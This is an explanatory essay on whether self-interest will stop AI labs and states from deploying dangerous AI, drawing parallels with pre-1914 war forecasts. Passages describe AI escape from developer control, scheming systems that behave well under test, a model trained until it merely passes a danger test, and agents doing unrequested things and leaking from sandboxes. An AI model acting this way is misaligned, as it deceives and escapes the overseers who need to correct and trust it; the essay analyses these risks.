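# Would rational labs and states deploy dangerous AI? The argument from self-interest and the forecasts of war made before 1914

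## Predicting what a dangerous act does and predicting whether anyone will do it

The argument from self-interest is the claim that no rational company or government will deploy an AI system likely to cause a catastrophe, because the catastrophe would ruin that company or government too. A mechanism forecast is a prediction of what will happen if someone does a certain act, and a behavioural forecast is a prediction of whether anyone will do it. The argument infers the second from the first. An engineer who warns that a bridge will collapse under a forty-tonne lorry has made a mechanism forecast. Whether a driver will take such a lorry across depends partly on whether the driver has heard the warning and how long the detour is.

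People made the same inference before the First World War. In the two best-known cases, Jan Bloch forecast what industrial war would be like and claimed that war had become impossible, and Norman Angell claimed that war does not pay, from which others inferred that it would not come. A general European war began in August 1914.

### Dangerous AI, deployment and loss of control

Dangerous AI is an AI system whose use carries a substantial chance of catastrophe. The catastrophe may come through misuse, as when someone builds a biological weapon with the system's help, or through loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their interests. Some experts think loss of control is implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction.

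California's 2025 law on frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems of their time, covers both routes. Its definition of "catastrophic risk", in AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The threshold is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured in a single incident, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The argument from self-interest depends on ruin, a much worse outcome that destroys what the actor most wants to keep, such as a state, a civilisation or human life. A large company can survive a billion-dollar accident and might knowingly risk one, so a system can meet California's definition without giving its developer the motive for restraint that the argument needs.

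To deploy an AI system is to put it to real use, inside or outside the developer's organisation. California law defines "deploy" more narrowly, as making a model available to third parties, and deals with internal use in separate provisions. The wider sense matters because, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), companies will use their most advanced future systems internally first. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, write that internal use can involve "helpful-only" versions of a model that comply with any request, write access to experimental code, and the ability to launch training runs. A lab could therefore deploy dangerous AI without its customers noticing any change. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, puts deployment at the point where a system leaves the laboratory or test environment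 and gains influence over the real world. He adds that this is sometimes a drawn-out process of many individual decisions, each giving the system a little more influence.

### Two forecasts, one product

The two kinds of forecast combine by multiplication:

chance of catastrophe from deployment = chance of deployment × chance of catastrophe given deployment

Suppose a system would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if someone deployed it. The overall risk is 0.6% if the chance of deployment is 2%, but 24%, forty times as high, if the chance of deployment is 80%. Two people could therefore agree on every technical question about the system and still differ this much in their estimates of the overall risk.

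Carlsmith keeps the two factors apart for this reason. He points out that a technology can be hard to make safe without many people using it unsafely. If engineers had never learned to build planes that reliably stay in the air, people would not fly, so there would not be constant crashes. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, likewise treat the claim that people might build and deploy power-seeking systems anyway as a separate step that needs its own reasons. Carlsmith's estimate of the overall danger extends the same multiplication to six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. The second is that there will be strong incentives to build and deploy powerful AI systems that plan and act on their own. In 2021 he put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 at roughly 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

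The chance that a system is deployed should be multiplied by the risk from deploying that same system. An AI system that misbehaves openly in testing may be very dangerous to deploy, but the misbehavior would also put most people off deploying it. Carlsmith expects such systems to stay mostly in the laboratory, and worries more about those that are useful and pass their tests. It would be an easy mistake to multiply the risk from deploying the first sort of system by the chance that someone deploys the second.

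### The five premises

The argument from self-interest is an attempt to show that the chance of deployment is close to zero whenever the danger is great. Stated in full, it needs five premises:

1. Deployment would probably bring ruin.
2. The people who decide believe this.
3. They rank ruin below what holding back would give them.
4. Their holding back lowers the chance of ruin.
5. Someone is able to hold back, and deployment happens only by such a decision.

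Only premise 1 is a mechanism forecast, and no amount of evidence for it will establish the other four.

A real danger will not deter decision-makers who do not believe in it. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that states stop developing superintelligence once the cost of losing control of it is high enough, but they concede that states act on the cost they perceive. Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt even premise 3, which looks safer because hardly anyone wants to be ruined. He notes that many people have risked their lives for power, glory, military victory or scientific discovery, and he does not regard the fact that an act would mean knowingly risking death as conclusive evidence that nobody will do it.

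Premise 4 depends on other actors. If a rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system, a lab that holds back may give up its profits and still share the catastrophe. Premise 5 concerns both organisations and the machines themselves. Many small permissions can add up to a deployment that nobody approved as a whole. A capable system might also break out of its test environment before anyone has decided to use it, which Carlsmith calls "unintentional deployment".

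### The argument as an inequality

Some algebra shows how strong each premise must be for the argument to work. Let *p* be the actor's estimate of the chance of ruin if it deploys, and *q* its estimate if it holds back. *q* can be above zero because others may deploy. Let *D* be the loss from ruin, *G* the gain from deploying safely, and *h* the value of holding back when no ruin follows.

Deploying is then worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pD* on average, and holding back is worth (1 − *q*)*h* − *qD*. An actor that maximises its expected payoff holds back when the second amount exceeds the first, which rearranges to:

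(*p* − *q*)*D* > (1 − *p*)*G* − (1 − *q*)*h*

On the left is the expected cost of ruin that the actor avoids by holding back. On the right is what it gives up.

If *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0, *D* = 100, *G* = 10 and *h* = 0, the left side is 20 and the right side is 8, so the actor holds back. The table below changes one of these numbers at a time. The last column gives the value at which the actor's choice changes.

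| Change | Left side | Right side | Choice | Premise that fails | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 8 | Hold back | None | |
| *p* = 0.02 | 2 | 9.8 | Deploy | 2 (or 1) | *p* ≈ 0.09 |
| *D* = 30 | 6 | 8 | Deploy | 3 | *D* = 40 |
| *q* = 0.18 | 2 | 8 | Deploy | 4 | *q* = 0.12 |
| *h* = −20 | 20 | 28 | Deploy | 3 | *h* = −12 |

With *p* at 0.02, the actor believes the danger is a tenth as large as before. If that belief is wrong, premise 2 has failed. If it is right, premise 1 has failed, and there was little danger to deter the actor.

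The two rows that break premise 3 are less obvious. An actor with *D* = 30 gambles even though it regards ruin as far worse than holding back, and as three times as bad as success is good. An actor with *h* = −20 also gambles, though it values holding back at −20 and ruin at −100. For this actor holding back is a loss, as it might be for a company that expects to go bankrupt or a state that expects to fall under a rival's power. Nobody prefers catastrophe to safety, but premise 3 is too weak to support the argument if that ranking is all it means. Ruin must be far enough below the alternative to outweigh the prize, given the odds.

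With *q* at 0.18, the actor believes ruin is almost equally likely whatever it does. If *q* equals *p*, the left side is zero for every value of *D*, so a worse catastrophe adds nothing to the case for restraint. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) models the race to advanced AI, and the harm from a shared catastrophe cancels out in a similar way. He says this refutes the widely held intuition that the prospect of a large enough disaster will restrain the racers.

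Premise 5 has no letter of its own. The inequality describes a choice and cannot describe a deployment that nobody chooses.

The algebra also shows that the argument can work even when ruin is unlikely. In Premise 1, deployment "probably" brings ruin, but in the worked example a one-in-five chance was enough to make the actor hold back. If *D* is 1,000 instead of 100, and *q* and *h* stay at zero, the actor holds back at any *p* above about 1%. Someone who really regards ruin as a hundred times as bad as success is good should refuse even quite small risks, provided that refusing removes them.

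Roussel and colleagues reach a similar threshold with a fuller model of two competing states. They measure the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence against the benefit of winning the race safely, which they set at 1, and they give racing a 15% chance of catastrophe. With those two figures, and with *q* and *h* at zero, the simpler inequality implies that a state should hold back once it thinks losing control would be more than about 5.7 times as bad as a safe win would be good. The thresholds in their own model also depend on the size of one state's lead, the winner's advantage, and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. For some values of these, the leading state pauses and the trailing state races.

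### July and August 1914

The war that Bloch and Angell had written about began with a crisis of barely five weeks. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy formed one alliance, and France and Russia another. Britain had an understanding with France and Russia but, as the Open University's *The July Crisis* explains, no treaty that obliged it to fight beside them. The main events, on the dates in Annika Mombauer's article for 1914-1918-online, *July Crisis 1914*, and in LibreTexts' *July Crisis*, were these:

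- **28 June.** Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb nationalist, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo.
- **5 July.** An Austro-Hungarian envoy arrived in Berlin. Germany promised its ally support even if a European war resulted, a promise that historians call the "blank cheque".
- **7 July.** Ministers in Vienna agreed, over the Hungarian prime minister's objections, to provoke a war with Serbia by means of an ultimatum.
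- **23 July.** Austria-Hungary delivered the ultimatum and gave Serbia forty-eight hours to answer.
- **25 July.** Serbia accepted almost all of the demands. Austria-Hungary broke off relations anyway.
- **26 July.** Britain proposed a conference, without success. Russia began military preparations in four districts.
- **28 July.** Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia.
- **30 July.** Tsar Nicholas II authorised the general mobilisation of the Russian army.
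- **1 August.** Germany declared war on Russia. Germany and France mobilised.
- **2 August.** German troops entered Luxembourg.
- **3 August.** Germany declared war on France.
- **4 August.** German troops invaded Belgium, and Britain declared war on Germany.

The same governments had avoided a general war in several earlier crises. Mombauer attributes the difference in 1914 partly to leaders who did not think war was the worst possible outcome, some of whom preferred to risk it rather than accept a decline in their country's standing. In the inequality, this attitude corresponds to a low value of *h*.

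Dangerous AI raises the same question because some of the people who warn of ruin are also building the technology. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement that Tan quotes at the start of his paper, which calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies have since continued to build more capable systems. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes the obvious objection that if everyone dies, the builders die too, so they cannot be following their own interests.

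## Arguments that labs and states will hold back out of self-interest

The shortest argument that self-interest will keep companies and governments from deploying dangerous AI is that the builders would die too. Other arguments appeal to what customers will buy, developers' reluctance to release a system with known faults, the caution that smaller disasters would prompt, or the harm that a race would do to every state in it. These arguments depend on different premises and differ in how much they claim, and it is easy to move from a weaker claim to a stronger one without noticing.

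"Labs should hold back" is advice, "labs would hold back if they understood the danger" is a conditional prediction, and "labs will hold back" is a forecast of behaviour. A doctor may be sure that a patient should stop smoking, and fairly confident that the patient would stop after seeing a scan of their lungs, but have no idea whether the patient will ever come in for the scan.

The advice to hold back is sound if deployment would probably bring ruin (premise 1), ruin is much worse for the actor than holding back (premise 3), and holding back makes ruin less likely (premise 4). The conditional prediction adds that the actor does what its interests require once it knows the facts. The forecast also requires that the people who decide already believe in the danger (premise 2) and that someone is able to stop the deployment (premise 5).

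### Unsafe products do not sell

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that firms have a commercial reason to keep AI under control. They say firms will always be tempted to let an AI system do a whole job, but this makes the system harder to follow and correct. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". This is one reason they expect people and organisations to remain in control of AI as it transforms the economy over decades, as electricity did.

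They add that organisations test a new system on less critical work before trusting it with anything important. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar point in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), where he ridiculed the idea that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it.

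This claim about what companies will do hardly requires anyone to fear ruin, because a company that cares only about next year's sales still has a reason to fix a product that misbehaves. The argument therefore doesn't need premise 2, provided that the faults that would lead to a catastrophe cause ordinary trouble first.

Much of the evidence comes from self-driving cars, where Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and had the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive, did worse on safety, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and it was still unclear how much these would hurt the company. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety was one cause of commercial success in this industry. Four companies are a small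 sample, though, and a regulator took away Cruise's licence, so its failure is evidence of the combined effect of the market and the state.

Waymo also appears to have held back out of self-interest in 2026. In November California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the United States, according to Fortune's report *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, although Waymo said nobody had been hurt. Carscoops reported that the company had also issued two safety recalls by the end of the month. California's order did not apply in other states, so the pause there was Waymo's own choice. It gave up some revenue, presumably to protect a much larger business that depends on the trust of passengers and regulators.

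Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* describes another recall, for a software fault that could make Waymo's cars slow down or stop for a school bus and then drive on while its stop arm was still out. The incentive had led Waymo to attempt a repair, but officials in Austin later reported more incidents after an earlier update and could see that the attempt had not fully worked. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* takes a less favourable view of the industry and predicts that without enough regulation and clear standards, self-driving companies will cut corners to reach the market quickly.

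### Harms that strike everyone at once

Waymo's restraint depended on the first failures being small. People saw the cars enter the closure and knew they were Waymo's. The regulator could still act, and Waymo could change its software and keep operating. After a catastrophe that struck everyone at once, there might be no regulator left to withdraw a company's licence, or any customers for it to lose.

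Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, often compares AI with jet aircraft. In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he says it would have been stupid to build the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people in it without testing it. Airliners became very safe through decades of careful engineering, and TIME's editors added a note about the trial and error this took. Aviation could learn this way because a crash killed the people on board but left everyone else able to study the wreckage.

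The market also does a poor job of discouraging harms that are hard to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast social media with self-driving cars. Critics have blamed recommendation algorithms for many social ills, but research has not settled how much harm they do, so no single company suffers the immediate damage to its reputation that follows a road accident. TikTok's success, meanwhile, pushed its competitors to rely more on such algorithms. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

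Liability is also limited by what a company is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering a deployment that would earn it $50 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, twenty times the profit. But the courts cannot take more than the company has, so its own expected loss is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, and the deployment still looks profitable.

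Economists call a cost that falls on other people an externality. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio applies the idea to AI and compares AI developers with fossil fuel companies and with the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. He also thinks uncertainty makes the problem worse, because developers who do not know how large a risk is can easily convince themselves that they will find a good enough solution.

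Narayanan and Kapoor concede much of this and list three ways their optimism about accidents could fail. The benefits of AI might be so great that competitors race anyway. A company might be so large that its bankruptcy would be little consolation, because it could "take down civilization with it". Or an obscure company might lose control of an AI agent that copies itself and spreads. These are close to the cases in which deployment would bring ruin, which the argument from self-interest has to cover, and the product argument is weakest there. For such cases they rely on other defences, such as decentralisation and resilience. They regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system pursues goals its developers never intended, as a speculative risk.

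Resilience has a larger place in their later work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central. Preparing in this way would make sense even if some developers were reckless. If capable models are widely available, a market that punishes most careless companies may not be enough, because a single company that escapes punishment can do the damage.

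### Developers want to live

A company's losses stop at bankruptcy, but the people who run it have their own lives and families to lose. In the online dialogue *People will try to make ASI*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, a fictional character called Bob makes this survival argument: "People won't build ASI if it would kill them". The argument doesn't depend on working courts or markets, or on concern for strangers. It also addresses part of the externality, since executives who would die in the catastrophe cannot shift that harm onto others.

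The people who decide whether to deploy can still ignore the deaths of everyone else. Someone who weighs only their own death against a large personal gain may accept a risk that would be indefensible if they also counted eight billion other people. Premise 3 therefore has to hold for the particular people who decide, whatever their ambitions.

Bob has a strong case if he means that people would not build something they were sure would kill them. But he can infer what labs will do from this only if premise 2 is true and the builders believe in the danger.

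Surveys give little reason to assume that decision-makers believe AI could destroy humanity. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports the answers of 119 chief executives at a Yale summit in June 2023. Of these, 34% thought AI could destroy humanity within ten years and 8% within five, while 58% said it could never happen and that they were not worried. Most ran companies in other industries, such as Walmart and Coca-Cola, but the survey still illustrates how widely well-informed people can disagree. The survival argument gives the 58% no reason to hold back.

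LeCun's opinion matters more, because he builds AI systems. In October 2026 he was still not worried about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He may be right, but if he is wrong, his wish to live will not protect anybody, because he sees no danger to himself.

*People will try to make ASI* gives several reasons why people inside a lab could be slow to recognize danger. A company finds it convenient to think its product is safe. An employee who concluded otherwise might have to leave a job that brings money, status and interesting work. People also get used to new capabilities, so one that would have alarmed them a few years earlier soon seems normal. The dialogue offers these as general observations about people and does not measure how strong the effects are among AI developers.

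Premise 4 of the survival argument also fails if a rival will deploy the same kind of system anyway. Some lab leaders assign a substantial probability to catastrophe and continue to build AI, so fear for one's life is not always enough to stop development.

### Problems that developers can see

LeCun is confident partly because he thinks the danger is low, and partly because he expects people not to build or deploy AI they know is unsafe. Taylor reports that at a press event in Paris in June 2023, LeCun said of future AI, "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". He made the same argument on Twitter that year in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. LeCun wrote that the worst that could happen was that nobody would find a way to make such systems safe "and we won't deploy them".

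Zvi Mowshowitz's *transcript and brief response to twitter conversation* (2023) preserves the exchange. In the discussion below it, a commenter separated two positions that readers were treating as one: "There is no threat", which is a forecast about mechanism, and "We will be able to see the threat and we will stop", which is a forecast about behaviour. Anyone who believes the second has good reason to support better measurement of risks and institutions that can call a halt. The commenter thought the real disagreements were about how much warning people will get and how reliably an organisation like Meta would stop.

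AI safety researchers call a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if they cannot. In the more careful version of the visibility argument, leaders are unlikely to deploy a system, or to let others deploy it, while a legible problem seems to them unsolved. The danger then comes mainly from illegible problems. Safety research that solves a legible problem may therefore remove the last obstacle to deployment while illegible problems remain.

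One objection to the argument from self-interest is that people easily overlook what they have an incentive to overlook. A company whose revenue and promotions depend on the next release can miss even a problem that is easy to understand. The argument also depends on how a problem appears to the people in charge. *People will try to make ASI* describes a company whose test for dangerous behaviour gives a warning. Because throwing away an expensive system is painful, the company keeps training it until the warning stops. The system may only have learned to pass the test, in which case the problem remains but is harder to detect, and the leaders believe they have solved it.

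Even leaders who understand a problem and admit that it is unsolved may deploy anyway, and safety cases show why. A safety case is a structured, auditable argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A company wanting high assurance might aim to show that its chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the company's lifetime is below 0.25%.

This target would be hard to meet for an AI system that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. The company would have to protect the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, from the best hackers of the most capable states. It would also have to rule out scheming, in which a system behaves well under test while secretly pursuing other goals. Even if the tests all went well and the company put the chance of scheming at 3%, it would need other safeguards to cut the risk twelvefold. A company could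 be 80% confident that its system was safe, and be right, but still be far from proving it to this standard.

A company that could not make the case might not wait, because the wait could last years, and a lab that stopped for that long while its rivals continued would no longer be at the frontier. Its leaders could also give an unselfish reason for going on. If they think their company is more careful than the others, they may conclude that the world is safer with it in the lead, where it can use its own powerful systems to reduce the dangers that its rivals create. This may be correct for the most careful company, but leaders of less careful companies are likely to find the reasoning just as persuasive, since most people think well of their own judgement.

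Restraint should become more likely as the estimated danger grows. Leaders who thought a catastrophe more likely than not might well stop and tell the public why. If they put the risk at 5% a year, which would be enormous in any other industry, they could still talk themselves into continuing. On this reasoning, companies will probably go ahead without a high-assurance safety case unless governments or an agreement among the labs hold everyone back. This is also a forecast and could be wrong, but it is based on how companies might act, whereas LeCun's remark depends on the unargued assumption that they won't build AI if it isn't safe.

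### Smaller disasters first

Perhaps labs and governments do not take the danger seriously now but will after something goes wrong. Bob argues in *People will try to make ASI* that an AI system would need frightening capabilities to take over, that small catastrophes will come before large ones, and that nobody wants to die, so people will coordinate once they have seen the small ones. LeCun gives some support to the expectation that AI will develop slowly enough for this to happen. Park (2026), in the Korean article *Yann LeCun: "AI domination of humanity is science fiction"*, quotes him as telling an audience in Seoul that AI evolves gradually across many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule over people.

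The warning argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on premise 2 being true today. The prediction is that a smaller disaster will make the premise true in time. For that to happen, the disaster has to come early enough, and people have to recognise what it means and respond by slowing down.

Minor incidents have been common. *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards* (Wray, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 233 documented AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. The count does not measure their severity, and wider use of AI would raise it even if the systems were becoming no more dangerous. Wray accepts that failures create urgency but complains that it comes too late.

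Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* that by late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which AI agents had done things nobody asked for, and OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July. These pauses are evidence for the warning argument, since a leading company interrupted its most valuable work. Parekh thought governments, by contrast, were mostly still debating, drafting and waiting.

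People also disagreed about what the incidents meant. Constantin (2026) reports in *'I think he's completely deluded'* that LeCun blamed them on leaks in sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which developers test AI systems. On that view, the remedy is a better sandbox. Someone who thinks the agents' behaviour reveals a deeper problem with how companies train them will see a reason to stop building more capable ones, so the same incident can make both people more confident in what they already believed.

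Even a warning that everyone understands may lead labs and states to speed up rather than hold back. *People will try to make ASI* predicts that companies and states will treat most signs of danger as proof that the good side must build it first. It also compares AI with nuclear weapons. In the early 1980s a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his commanders it was a false alarm before he could be sure. There have been about twenty other documented close calls. States have monitored one another's missiles and avoided using their own, which is a considerable achievement, but none of these close calls led them to give the weapons up.

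Getting a warning in time may be the hardest condition to meet. A capable system with harmful goals would have a reason to behave well while people could still punish it, so the clearest warning might never come. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an important engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a system's internals and that better AI also helps to detect deception. If they are right, developers will still get warnings from systems that have learned to deceive them.

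### Why racing may serve no state

Governments have a motive that companies lack, which is fear of domination by another state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, take on the view that a state should therefore race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every area of thought. They identify four assumptions behind that view:

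1. It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other actor is already racing or is likely to.

They at first accept all four, and argue that racing would still be a mistake. A race would raise several risks, including takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals, misuse by whoever controls them, and preventive war by a state afraid of losing. For the last two risks, their sources include Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), which also opposes a race on the grounds of each state's own interests. A race would leave too little time for political responses such as treaties and new laws. Safety research would also suffer, because much of it aims to find out whether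 a system is dangerous, and the answer is of little use if nobody can stop.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question how much there is to gain from leading. Rivals could steal a leading lab's model, or sabotage or bomb its data centres, and rapid progress could leave no human in control of the result. They represent the effect of these arguments with payoffs, which are numbers for how well a state does in each situation. They intend the order of the numbers to matter more than their size.

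| Payoff to one state | Neither races | It alone races | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the pro-racing view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 2 against 0), but both do better if neither races than if both do. In the last row, a state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but does better by racing if its rival races (1 against 0). On these numbers, a state that cannot influence its rival and is at all unsure what the rival will do should race.

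So the case for restraint depends on one state's choice influencing its rival's, which is a form of premise 4. Let *a* be the chance that the rival races if this state races, and *b* the chance that it races if this state holds back. Using the last row, racing is worth 3 − 2*a* on average and holding back is worth 3 − 3*b*, so holding back is better when *b* is less than two-thirds of *a*. If the rival would race with 90% probability against a racing opponent, restraint has to lower that probability to below 60%. The payoffs are only rough, so the exact threshold should not be given much weight, but the example shows that the influence has to be large.

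Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state can influence whether its rivals race. Racing gives them a reason to race too, while a state that holds back can also offer cooperation or threaten retaliation. They wrote in 2025 that no true race to AGI had begun, citing low government investment and the movement of researchers between leading labs and countries. They decline to say what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race no matter what. They mention but set aside the possibility that human extinction would be much worse for a state than domination by its rival. If "both race" were worth −1 instead of 1, holding back would be at least as good as racing, whatever the rival did.

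They conclude that states *should* not race, but they do not predict that states will take this advice. They have good reason for caution, since they wrote the paper partly because powerful people disagree with them. They quote a US government plan with "Winning the Race" in its title and a congressional commission's proposal for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Such a paper is therefore not evidence that states will hold back.

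Narayanan and Kapoor come closer to a forecast. They see no straightforward reason to expect countries to race each other into unsafe uses of AI, because a country that neglects safety will mostly suffer the accidents itself. They compare this with nuclear power, where there was no arms race and local fears held the industry back in many countries. Their analysis leaves out military AI, and the comparison holds only for accidents that stay mostly within one country's borders.

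Deterrence could also lead states to hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues propose mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, under which states would sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence, and each would show restraint because it expected sabotage. This reasoning applies only once all the states understand their situation. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe, "key stakeholders have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work". A government that saw no great danger in its own project, and did not expect its rivals to see one either, would have no reason to slow down.

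## Jan Bloch's forecast of industrial war and his claim that war had become impossible

Like deterrence between AI projects, Jan Bloch's case for peace could only work if governments understood what a war would do to them. Bloch (1836–1902) was a banker and railway financier from Radom, in the part of Poland that Russia ruled. English and French writers often call him Jean or Ivan de Bloch. Germany's defeat of France in 1870–71 made him doubt that war could still settle disputes between European states. He left finance to study the question, and in 1898 he published *The Future of War* in Russian, in six volumes and more than 3,000 pages. He had no military experience. The historian Michael Howard still called it the first work of modern operational analysis, as Farrugia (2013) reports in *Failure of Imagination?*

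Most English readers knew only *Is War Now Impossible?* (London, 1899), an abridgement drawn from the last volume. W. T. Stead, a British journalist who campaigned for peace, opened it with a long record of his conversations with Bloch. Stead called this record a "free rendering", so some of Bloch's most quoted remarks may be partly in Stead's words. The author's preface and the chapters are Bloch's own text in translation.

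Bloch was writing about a war between Europe's two great-power alliances. He knew colonial expeditions and small wars were still going on and did not claim they would stop.

### From smokeless powder to revolution

Bloch's forecast starts with gunpowder. The old powder had covered battlefields in smoke, which hid the soldiers and spoiled their aim. The new powder gave off almost none, so a rifleman could see his target clearly and no puff of smoke revealed his position. Bloch added that a rifle shot was inaudible beyond about 900 yards, so men farther away would fall with no visible or audible cause.

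The magazine rifle let a soldier fire several shots without reloading. Bloch reckoned that an ordinary soldier could now fire twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870. The bullets also flew flatter, so a bullet could hit anybody along 660 yards of its path. An older bullet passed over everyone's heads and was dangerous only where it came down. On an index of effectiveness that Bloch took from a Professor Gebler, the German Mauser rifle of 1871 scored 100. The rifles that the French and German armies carried in the 1890s scored 433 and 474, and the newest American one scored 1,000. Bloch expected calibres to shrink to about 3 mm, so that a soldier could carry 575 cartridges instead of the 84 he had carried in 1877. The main armies of 1914 still used rifles of between 6.5 and 8 mm.

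Artillery had improved even more. Bloch quotes a French estimate from 1891 that a modern field gun was 5 times as effective per shot as a gun of 1870 and fired 2 to 2.5 times as fast. He gives the combined improvement as 12 to 15 times, although those numbers multiply to 10 to 12.5.

Bloch was sometimes careless in more important ways. Using figures from the Prussian general Rohne, he calculated the effect of shelling on 10,000 men attacking a fortified position across 2,200 yards of open ground. The defenders' guns would have time to fire 1,450 rounds, scattering 275,000 bullets and fragments, of which 10,330 would hit someone. Bloch concluded that every man in the force might be struck. But some men would be hit several times and others not at all. If the hits fell at random, the share of men with no hit would be e^(−1.033), or about 36%, so some 3,600 men would come through the shelling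 unhurt. The attack would still be a disaster, but the force would not be annihilated. Bloch made a similar calculation for the ammunition that French and Russian batteries carried, which he thought was enough to disable six million men, though carrying that much ammunition did not mean they would disable that many.

Soldiers would respond to all this fire by digging. A man in a trench exposes only his head and hands, about an eighth of his height, and can rest his rifle on the edge. Bloch gives one estimate that 100 men in a trench could disable 336 out of 400 attackers while they crossed the last 300 yards, leaving 64 to face the 100. People often summarise this as a fourfold advantage for entrenched men. If the defenders disabled 336 men however many came, the attackers would need 436 to arrive with equal numbers, a little over four to one. Bloch also cites French statisticians who thought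 the attackers would need eight to one.

Neither side was likely to have such a superiority. Cooper, in *Excerpts from Cooper.PACIFISM*, describes Bloch's basic assumption as a terrible equality between the two alliances, which could produce only stalemate. Bloch counted about 5.1 million men for Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy, and 5.3 million for France and Russia. He expected a belt of ground a thousand paces wide to separate the armies, under fire too heavy for anyone to cross. Commanders would try to attack in the old way, lose enormous numbers of men, and give up. Bloch thought many officers would be dead within weeks, and that without them, armies made up largely of reservists would turn into mobs.

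Bloch expected the war would then become a contest of economic endurance. He put the cost of keeping a soldier in the field at ten francs, or eight shillings, a day. For ten million men, this comes to £4 million a day, or £1.46 billion a year. By his count, all the wars in Europe from Waterloo to 1878 had together cost £1.25 billion.

Food worried Bloch more than money, and he summed up the future of war as "not fighting, but famine". Without imports, Germany would have lacked bread for 102 days in 1895. Mobilisation would take away at least half of the strong men who worked its fields, and the armies would take over the railways that fed the cities. Bloch noted that the districts that grew the least food also had the most socialists, and he expected hunger there to lead to revolution.

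Bloch's case depends on how long a war would last. The Prussian field marshal Moltke had thought that a future war would take at least two years to decide. Bloch thought that a war lasting most of a year would bring general bankruptcy and famine. If both estimates were right, societies would collapse before their armies could win.

### How the forecast compares with 1914–1918

In *Rumors of War and Infernal Machines* (2005), Charles Gannon called Bloch's forecast an "almost flawless prevision" of the stalemate on the Western Front. That praise is fair, but the stalemate was only one part of the forecast.

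| Bloch's forecast | What happened in 1914–1918 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Modern fire makes attacks across open ground ruinous | Attackers suffered enormous losses from the first weeks | Right |
| Everybody entrenches, and the defender has a large advantage | Trenches ran from the Swiss border to the North Sea by the end of 1914 | Right |
| Rifles cause most of the casualties | Artillery caused most of them | Wrong |
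| Neither side can break the other's line | The Western Front hardly moved for over three years, but the east was more mobile and the western stalemate ended in 1918 | Partly right |
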